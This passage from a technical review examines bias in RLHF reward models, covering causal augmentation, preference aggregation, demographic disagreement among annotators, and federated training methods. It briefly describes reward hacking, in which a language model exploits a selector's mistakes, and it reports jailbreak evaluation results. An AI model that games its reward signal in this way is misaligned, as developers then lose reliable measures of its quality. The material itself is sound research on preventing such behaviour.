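For example, making an explanation of exercise clearer might also make it longer, and the causal pair could then teach the reward model to favor length. If the same two explanations appear under a question about tax, the clearer one is no more helpful, so the pair is labeled a tie, which teaches the model not to reward the extra length. Nobody has to identify length as the problem, whereas the augmentation in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* required a named feature and always labeled the response with that feature as the worse one.

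The loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta r) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta r) + \log \sigma(-\Delta r)\bigr]$$

where Δ*r* is the difference between the two scores and λ, set to 1, is the weight on ties. Each tie contributes least when the two scores are equal. A tie with a score difference of 2 contributes 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a difference of zero.

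These are RewardBench accuracies, in percent, for Bradley–Terry reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts.

| Training | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

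Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, and it did worse on hard chat comparisons. Crome did better than RRM on reWordBench, which rewords comparisons without changing their meaning. When scoring two responses together, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. However, its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the original comparisons, against 21.5% for RRM, so it remained sensitive to features that shouldn't matter.

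The neutral pairs contributed to these results, since training on causal pairs alone was less robust than any version with neutral pairs. But a reward model trained on neutral pairs could learn to ignore length only when an answer is irrelevant, and still reward it when the answer is relevant. Crome's theoretical analysis also assumes perfect rewrites, in which changing a quality never changes a surface feature. The exercise example violates this assumption.

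Later work tries to make the alterations more precise or to do without them. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to change superficial wording and checks that features such as numbers in mathematical answers stay the same. This avoids some of the unrequested changes that language models make when rewriting text, but the rules can cover only features someone has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation in two. One part predicts the reward, while training removes information about the reward from the other. The labels still determine what belongs in the first part, so a feature that biased annotators consistently reward could end up there too, because it helps predict their choices.

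### Removing something people want

Singhal and colleagues point out that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. Suppose each fact in an answer is worth 1 point and takes 20 words, and annotators add an unjustified 0.01 points per word. An answer with five facts should score 2 points more than one with three, but the annotators' choices imply a difference of 2.4. Because length and the number of facts are perfectly correlated in this data, removing all correlation between reward and length would remove the whole 2.4 points, including the 2 points for the extra facts.

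Altered answers can separate the two. If annotators compare a three-fact answer with a padded version of the same three facts, their preference for the padded version reveals the 0.01 points per word. Subtracting only that amount leaves the correct difference of 2. A developer who can make clean alterations should therefore prefer them to removing correlations. The objection still applies if the alterations are poor, or if people actually want the feature. Some readers may find a longer explanation of the same facts easier to follow, and a tie label would wrongly teach the reward model that the extra length has no value to them. Fein and colleagues' audit suggests that some developers already overcorrect for length.

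### A judge that shares the annotators' bias

Most of these methods replace some human judgement with a language model's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that language models pick up human biases from their training, but expect recognising a bias to be easier than avoiding it. Their judge's results supported this for most of the biases in CogBias. But a judge that shares a bias will give biased choices a low *D* and sound ones a high *D*, so the formula will keep the biased labels and discard the sound ones.

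A language model can also be more biased than people. The commercial judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, favoured agreeable responses more than people did. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a weaker model, Gemma 3, in place of Gemini, Crome still beat the other methods. This suggests that Crome doesn't need the strongest available model. It is weaker evidence against a bias shared by Gemma and Gemini, since Google developed both.

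When a question has a known answer, developers can test for this by collecting examples of each bias and checking how often the judge identifies the biased choice. They can then leave β unchanged for any bias where the judge's accuracy is close to chance. If the judge is only slightly better than guessing, distinguishing its accuracy from chance takes more than the 20 examples per bias that Horter and colleagues used for calibration.

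The judge can't be tested on questions that have no known correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only for biases that psychologists have established in long-running experiments. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the popular answer contradicts the rules of probability, but it doesn't extend to whether an answer should be blunt or comforting. A judge that called one of these preferences a bias would reduce the influence of everyone who holds it.

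## When groups of annotators disagree

Two people can disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or comforting without either being wrong. There is no error to correct, so the methods in the previous section don't apply. A reward model can still be biased, because its scores depend on whom the developer asked and on how training combined their answers.

### How training combines comparisons

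Most reward models receive no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

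Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always chooses the response they prefer.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Sum | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The reward model puts B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. It predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, so training matches each response's total instead:

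$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted total on the left, so the rewards must be in the same order as the actual totals on the right. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

B is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. But B's lead depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Even with C, A comes first if annotators see each pair containing C less than half as often as they see A and B together. A developer's choice of which responses to compare can therefore determine which group's favorite comes first.

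Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8, and A would come first with 1.2.

### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. After the company trains the chatbot on their feedback, it mentions the grant less often.

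Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from an irrelevant paragraph about the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income students, gain 10 points. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the response that mentions the grant gets a fitted reward 1.39 lower. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from comparisons like these.

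Pooling can fail even when the majority is right about every pair. In the earlier example, suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The average values are 6, 1 and 0.2, and the majority vote on every pair matches that order, but the reward model still puts B first.

The pooled order matches the averages if differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Carelessness might fit that condition, but a group with a strong interest in one topic doesn't. The average isn't always the right target either, because extreme preferences can shift it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

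### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of rewards, to represent how much its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

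where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. In both, the spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't indicate which standard applied. In the normal-curve version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward when the training data covered only helpfulness, and 77% when they covered only harmlessness. With both together, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that the data mixed two standards.

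A developer can use the spread to avoid divisive responses by ranking each response on a low percentile of its rewards. For example, a response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a first percentile of −1.7, so it ranks below a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whose first percentile is −0.2.

The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse when responses were ranked by mean score, with rates of 30.5% and 32.1%. When responses were ranked by the first percentile instead, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, and the models' accuracy at identifying the more helpful response was about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

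This test involved two standards rather than two groups of people. When groups disagree, using a low percentile gives nearly a veto to whoever likes a response least. Using a low percentile would still leave out the Pell Grant, because most students lose a little from reading about it. The method is better suited to finding divisive responses than to choosing between them.

It can also be impossible to identify the groups from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, but everyone in the first ranks B second, while half the people in the second rank it last. Asking each person to rank all three would reveal the difference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*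 (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that preferences over three responses are necessary when differences between annotators are unobserved.

### Whose preferences do reward models match?

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) tests whether reward models agree with some groups more than others. It uses PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and more than 1,500 people around the world, who rated the responses and gave details about themselves. For nine public reward models, it measures how often the model and the user ranked two responses in the same order. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, and how many of the nine models showed a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

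| Attribute | Gap across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |

The size of a gap depends partly on the number of groups. With ten religious groups, some of them probably small, chance alone would put the highest and lowest agreement rates some way apart. The smaller gaps for ethnicity are better evidence of a real difference, because they were significant for every model. But a low rate doesn't prove that a reward model is biased against a group, because any reward model will agree less often with a group whose members answer less consistently.

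Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because some regions supply more of the annotators. They couldn't check this because developers rarely document who labelled their data. In an audit, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that some reward models matched people's opinions more closely than others, but that the differences between social groups were consistent across models. A common source of bias, such as similar training data, could explain this consistency.

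Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group. A reward model gave the non-religious answers the highest average score, −6.33, compared with −6.94 for Christian answers and −7.08 for Muslim ones. These scores measure how the reward model treats a language model's impression of each group, which may be a stereotype.

Their repair method, FaRM, uses pairs of these answers that the reward model had scored very differently. It trains the model to score them more equally by minimising

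$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(a_1) - r(a_2))^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two groups' answers, θ holds the model's parameters, $\theta_0$ holds their original values and λ sets how strongly training preserves them. The average gap in agreement across attributes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for another. But their scores on ordinary benchmark comparisons also fell, by 3 to 11 points depending on the category.

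A model can narrow the gap between groups by agreeing less with all of them. With λ = 0, a model that gave every response the same score would minimise this loss but be useless. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some groups that the models had matched poorly, but that it could fall for others and could fall modestly overall. Evaluations of this kind of repair should therefore report each group's agreement as well as the gap.

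### Training on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer changes who provides the feedback, which the audits don't show. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses on five qualities, producing 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a language model without safety filtering.

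Raters of the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These group comparisons come from a regression on ordered ratings, so the percentages aren't differences in average scores.

Members of the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A reward model for women or for conservatives would therefore still have to combine conflicting preferences.

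The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores about 5 percentage points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, with a similar difference between White and Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's. These differences don't show that one group gave better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini's standards may be closer to some groups' than to others'.

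How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. They tried five ways of turning several people's toxicity ratings of a response into training data:

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average | −0.229 |
| The majority's | −0.158 |
| One chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only those on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Using only unanimous ratings discards most of the data, which may explain why it did so badly. Data quantity is less likely to explain the difference between averaging and majority voting, since both give one rating per response. Averaging preserves the distinction between split and unanimous decisions, which majority voting removes. This suggests that some of the disagreement was informative.

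Finer rating scales helped too. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198, although the two-point version also left out neutral ratings.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety. Their results support keeping the raters' disagreement in the data when the goal is lower toxicity. The results don't show that the resulting models serve each group better, because one automated judge measured toxicity for all groups.

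### Rules for combining groups' rewards

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can fit a separate reward model for each group and choose explicitly how to combine them. The simplest rule is to average the groups' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains the language model for the group with the lowest reward. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules, proposed by Park and colleagues in 2024, that includes both ideas:

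$$\text{combined reward} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is group *i*'s reward and *N* is the number of groups. The rule is defined as the average at α = 0. The result approaches the lowest group reward as α becomes more negative and the highest as α becomes more positive.

Suppose three groups give response X rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and response Y rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

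| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| α = 5 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| α = −5 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Lowest reward | 0.10 | 0.50 |

No rule is neutral here. Averaging lets gains to two groups outweigh a large loss to the third, while the lowest-reward rule prevents that trade-off however large the gains are.

All of these rules need rewards that are comparable between groups, which Bradley–Terry models don't provide. A group whose rewards all happen to be 10 higher will almost never have the lowest reward. A group that answers more consistently gets a wider range of rewards, and so has more influence over the average. A developer has to put the rewards on a common scale first, and the choice of scale affects which groups the result favors.

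Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz report in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. This is probably because a small group supplies fewer comparisons, which makes its reward model less accurate. In their alternative, the groups' reward models share part of what they learn.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* proposes PA-RLHF, which keeps preference groups separate while learning rewards. In a controlled test without noise, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Separate rewards work well if each group can have its own model, but if everyone has to use the same model, the developer still needs a rule for combining the rewards.

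### Scoring responses without sharing preferences

Separate rewards also make it possible to train a shared language model without collecting everyone's preferences. Each group acts as one client and keeps its own data. The server sends responses to the groups, which score them and return only the scores, whereas clients in federated averaging return model parameters.

Srewa and colleagues test this approach on opinion surveys. The language model reads a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people would choose each answer. Each group scores the prediction with PluralLLM, a small neural network that the groups trained together beforehand using federated averaging. PluralLLM takes a few examples of a group's survey answers and predicts how the group would answer a new question. The closer the language model's prediction is to PluralLLM's, the higher the group's reward. The server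 combines the rewards and uses the result to update the language model.

Suppose 90% of annotators in two groups would answer yes to a question, but only 30% in a third group would. Each group's reward is 1 minus the distance between the language model's prediction and the group's actual percentage. Predicting 90% maximizes the average reward, giving the groups 1, 1 and 0.4. Predicting 60% maximizes the lowest reward, giving all three groups 0.7.

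In this example, a server that receives a group's scores for two different predictions can work out the group's figure exactly, even though the group's data stay private. This would expose the group's predicted opinion, but not any member's answers.

The 2025 study compares four ways to combine the groups' rewards: the average, the lowest, the highest, and a new adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, treating each country as a client.

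The results are weak evidence for the adaptive rule. When the language model ranked the answers, the adaptive rule had the highest average score, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging. For the worst-served country, it scored 0.45, slightly below the 0.47 for plain averaging. The study's discussion mistakenly gives 0.61 as the worst country's score.

The adaptive rule also switches to plain averaging when a fairness index reaches 0.9. For each question, the index is

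$$\frac{1}{1 + (\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

calculated from the groups' rewards and then averaged over questions. Two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 have an index of 0.92, so the rule would treat them as equal enough and average them. On two of the measures used for predicted shares, the model already had an index of 0.97 or 0.98 before this training began. It is therefore unsurprising that the adaptive rule and plain averaging gave nearly identical results when those measures served as rewards.

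### APPA's adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raise the threshold to 0.99 and test the rule more widely. For each group *g*, the server keeps a running score $h_g$, made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the group's latest average reward. The group's weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}$$

with a temperature *T* of 0.1. For two groups with past scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the exponentials are $e^1 = 2.7$ and $e^5 = 148$, so the weights are about 0.02 and 0.98. The group that is already doing well keeps some influence, but very little. A gap of 0.02 between past scores would give much more even weights, of about 0.45 and 0.55.

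While the fairness index is below 0.99, the server combines the rewards with a log-sum-exp rule:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

In the earlier survey example, APPA's prediction would hover around 68%. Above 68%, the rewards are unequal enough for the weights to favour the third group. Below 68%, the rule reverts to averaging, which favours the other two. The groups would receive rewards of about 0.78, 0.78 and 0.62, which is between the results of the average and lowest-reward rules.

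Srewa and colleagues present the log-sum-exp rule as a way to favour groups that are behind. Each group's influence on training is proportional to

$$\alpha_g\, e^{\alpha_g r_g}$$

The first factor does favour groups with low past scores. With weights of 0.02 and 0.98 and current rewards equal to the past scores, the lower-scoring group has about 88 times as much influence as the other.

But the exponential depends on the current reward as well as the weight. When two groups have similar weights, it gives more influence to the one with the higher reward on the current question, as a positive α does in Park and colleagues' family. If the groups have past scores of 0.72 and 0.70 and current rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the first group has about 16% more influence, even though it is already ahead on both. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule might not favour the group that is behind on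 any given response.

With many groups, the exponential matters less because each weight is usually small. The rule therefore mostly works as claimed, but mainly because of the weights, not the log-sum-exp. A plain weighted average with the same weights would always give more influence to the group with the lower past score. The experiments don't compare the rule with this average, so they don't show that the more complicated formula helps.

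### Where APPA wins and loses

The tests used three small language models and two sets of surveys. In the international one, the groups were countries. In OpinionQA, a US survey, they were defined by features such as religion, income and political party. The models either predicted the share of respondents choosing each answer or ranked the answers. In the table, the first number is the average score across groups and the second is the worst group's score. Higher scores are better.

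| Survey and task | Model | Average rule | Lowest-reward rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, shares | Gemma 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| International, ranking | Gemma 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
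| | Qwen 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US, shares | Gemma 2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US, ranking | Gemma 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

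APPA had the best average and worst-group scores in every international test. The paper's reported improvement of up to 28% for the worst group comes from Gemma's international ranking, where the score rose from 0.359 with averaging to 0.461 with APPA.

APPA did less well on the US survey. When Qwen predicted shares, APPA's average was 0.780, compared with 0.823 for the lowest-reward rule. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. On the US ranking task, the worst group scored higher with the lowest-reward rule than with APPA for Llama and Qwen, and Gemma's average was higher with plain averaging. For Gemma and Qwen, the worst group had scored slightly higher after supervised fine-tuning, before any of the three rules was used.

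APPA often beat the lowest-reward rule on the worst group's score. This can happen because the rule uses whichever group has the lowest reward on each question, while the score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. The group with the lowest average may not have the lowest reward on every question. Many of the differences are also only 0.01 to 0.03, and the paper reports no error bars, so some could be due to chance.

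A more basic limitation is that PluralLLM's predictions are used both to train the language model and to score it. Srewa and colleagues use predictions because each country answered only some of the survey questions. But if PluralLLM wrongly predicts that a small group agrees with the others, a language model that repeats the mistake gets a high score. The results therefore show how well each rule matches predicted opinions. Testing against the groups' actual survey answers would show whether the advantage extends to real opinions.

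Predicting people's opinions is also easier than giving answers that satisfy them. A model can correctly predict that 60% of a country would say yes and 40% would say no, but a user who asks for advice usually wants a single recommendation, which may please only one side. Srewa and colleagues have not yet tested APPA on longer answers that give advice.

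## Training a reward model when preferences stay with clients

Most corrections for bias need someone to read the comparisons, but the developer can't do this when the comparisons stay with the clients and the server receives only trained models. The developer can still audit the finished reward model with new pairs of responses, but can't check whether a bias came from the labels.

The developer decides how much each client counts when the server averages their updates. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for federated RLHF by dividing 92,858 comparisons of summaries among the 53 annotators who made them. One annotator made a single comparison and another made 12,985. If the server weights clients by their number of comparisons, the second annotator gets 14% of the total weight. Equal weights would prevent this, but the first annotator's single comparison would then count as much as all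 12,985 of the second's.

Sampling matters too, because only a few clients take part in each round. Suppose 30 clients prefer simple explanations, 10 prefer expert ones, and the server draws five clients at random each round. It draws nobody from the smaller group in 22% of rounds, and that group has a majority in only 9%.

Privacy measures can make a biased client harder to notice. Wu and colleagues suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result, so the server can't see whether one client's model differs sharply from the rest.

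### FedBis

Wu and colleagues' simpler method, FedBis, trains a binary selector, a language model that takes a prompt and two responses and picks "A" or "B". An ordinary reward model scores the two responses separately and keeps both calculations in memory during training, which is demanding for a phone. The selector's numerical outputs for A and B serve the same purpose as two rewards, though it can't score a response on its own. Because it processes the responses together, it can also choose response X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which a reward model can't.

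The method has four steps:

1. Each client asks a language model questions, receives two responses to each and picks the better one. The client stores every comparison in both orders, so the selector can't learn to favour whichever response comes first.
2. The server sends the selector to a sample of clients. Each trains it for 30 steps on its own comparisons and returns it, and the server averages the results. This continues for 500 rounds.
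3. The server has a language model write several responses to prompts of its own, and the selector picks the better response in every pair.
4. The server trains the language model on these choices with DPO.

Any bias in the selector reaches the language model, even though the clients' comparisons never do. With four responses per prompt, the selector labels six pairs, and all six labels can contain the same bias.

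### FedBiscuit

Wu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in FedBis. Clients with different preferences train the selector toward conflicting choices, and the language model can learn to exploit a single selector's mistakes without improving, a problem called reward hacking. Their second method, FedBiscuit, therefore trains three or five selectors, each with its own cluster of clients.

The server first trains each selector for 50 rounds on random samples of clients, so that the selectors differ. It then sends all of them to every client. Each client measures each selector's prediction loss on comparisons the client has held back, and reports the losses to the server. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss.

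This can leave some clusters much larger than others, so the server caps the largest cluster, moves the surplus clients to their next-best selectors, and repeats until the cluster sizes differ by at most one. It forms new clusters every 50 or 100 rounds, depending on the task.

Between these reassignments, each sampled client trains its own cluster's selector. The server updates selector *u* by

$$\phi_u^{\text{new}} = \Bigl(1 - \sum_{m} p_m\Bigr)\phi_u^{\text{old}} + \sum_{m} p_m\,\phi_u^{m}$$

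where $\phi_u^m$ is the version that client *m* returns, $p_m$ is the client's weight, and the sums cover the sampled clients in that cluster. The first term stops the selector from jumping around when few of its clients take part. It also makes learning slow. If 40 clients have equal weights and two of the sampled clients belong to a cluster, its selector moves only 5% of the way towards the average of their two models.

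When the server later needs to label a pair of responses, each selector votes and the majority wins.

### When a minority can change the vote

Suppose FedBiscuit uses three selectors, and a minority with its own preferences fills one of the three clusters. The minority's vote then matters only when the other two selectors disagree, in which case it decides the result.

| Question | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Minority cluster | Result |
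|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert explanation? | Simple | Simple | Expert | Simple |
| Humorous or serious? | Humorous | Serious | Humorous | Humorous |

The expert explanations that only the minority prefers never win the vote, but the minority's preference on humour always does. Mistakes by the selectors would give the minority a little more influence. If each selector misjudges its cluster's preference 10% of the time, independently of the others, the expert explanation wins the vote 17% of the time.

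A smaller minority might not control even one selector. With 40 clients, each cluster contains 13 or 14, so a group of five has to share its cluster with at least eight others. A group could win with little more than a third of all clients if it had a narrow majority in two clusters and each selector followed its cluster's majority. Grouping similar clients together makes that unlikely.

FedBis's single averaged selector would probably choose the simple explanation too, so the vote is no worse for the minority on this question. Voting mainly helps by making reward hacking harder, since a language model has to exploit flaws in two selectors instead of one.

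### What the benchmark measured

Wu and colleagues tested the two methods by using them to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. An automated judge, Auto-J, then compared the models' summaries of 6,553 posts with summaries written by people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Auto-J preferred the summary from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Model used as selector | FedBis | FedBiscuit, three selectors | FedBiscuit, five selectors |
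|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 82.6 | 81.9 | 79.3 |

Gemma won 67.3% of the comparisons before this training, but only 49.0% when clients instead trained it directly on their own preference data with DPO. Wu and colleagues suggest this was because the responses in the clients' data didn't resemble the model's own.

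Clustering helped with only one of the three selectors. Wu and colleagues say this is because the annotators had met occasionally to agree on their standards, which left few conflicting preferences to separate.

The second task compared the models' answers to questions with GPT-4's. Gemma's win rate rose from 2.4% to 4.6% with FedBis, and Llama's from 4.8% to 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The best results for FedBis and FedBiscuit on Llama differed by 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 points on each. The experiment simulated 200 clients by dividing a public dataset unevenly by topic, and used the number of likes each answer had received as a stand-in for preferences. Clusters based on loss could therefore reflect topics as much as values.

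These results show that federated training can raise the scores an automated judge gives a language model's responses. Nobody compared those responses with what individual clients or groups wanted, so the results leave open whose preferences the model satisfies.

### Sharing the policy instead of the reward

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, keep the reward function on the client. Each client *k* adds its own feedback $H_k$ to a basic reward that comes from the task:

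$$R_k(s,a) = R_k^0(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a)$$

Here λ sets the weight of the feedback. The client trains a copy of the shared policy, for example a language model, on this reward and sends the server only the change in the policy. The server averages the changes, weighting all clients equally regardless of how much data each has.

Keeping preferences with clients hides the feedback, but its biases still reach the shared policy. The method aims to maximise the average of the clients' expected returns, which is the same as maximising the return from their average reward if all clients face the same environment. In that case, if 30 clients add 1 point when the system agrees with them and 10 subtract 1 point, the shared policy trains as if everyone had added 0.5. The server also has no reward model to audit, so it can look for the bias only in the policy's behaviour.

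Fan and colleagues mention that the server could use a median instead of the average to limit the effect of outliers. In this example, a median would reflect the 30 clients and leave out the other 10, so a rule that protects against a few careless clients can also exclude a minority.

The paper's convergence guarantee applies to the average across clients, so a particular client may not benefit. In tests on film ratings and reviews, Fan and colleagues report that the method performed about as well as centralised training and improved personalisation.

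### One starting point for opposite preferences

When clients want opposite things, no single reward model can suit them all. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses federated training only to produce an initial model, which each client fine-tunes on its own comparisons.

They tested this on 40 simulated clients with about 1,200 training comparisons each. The two responses in each comparison differed either in being simple or expert, or in being humorous or serious. Each client preferred one style from each pair, which gave four groups. The researchers trained several starting models, either for 200 rounds or with an equal amount of centralised training, and measured how well each model predicted each client's choices before and after ten steps of local fine-tuning. In the balanced test, each group had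 10 clients. In the unbalanced test, the two groups that preferred simple responses had 15 clients each and the two that preferred expert ones had 5 each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Balanced, before | Balanced, after | Unbalanced, before | Unbalanced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 50.4 | 93.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| One model trained on pooled data | 50.5 | 52.2 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
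| A separate model for each true group | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Federated averaging with equalised sampling | – | – | 55.0 | 92.4 |

With balanced groups, the averaged model was no better than guessing at first, but after ten steps it beat models trained separately for each group. With unbalanced groups, the same ten steps did not improve it. The researchers then changed only the sampling, so that each round included one client from each group and a fifth client chosen at random from all clients. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning to 92.4%.

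Kim and colleagues explain these results by separating two things that a reward model has to learn: how the responses differ, such as in simplicity, and which kind of response the client prefers. All clients need the first, so averaging their models strengthens it. They disagree about the second, so in balanced groups their preferences cancel out. Each client then only has to adjust the averaged model towards its own preference.

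The reward margins support this explanation. The margin is the score of the response the client prefers minus the score of the other, so it is negative when the model gets a pair wrong. On the pairs that each starting model got wrong, the average margin was −2.3 with balanced groups and −27.0 with unbalanced ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of −2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 9% for the client's actual choice, and a margin of −27 corresponds to about one in 500 billion.

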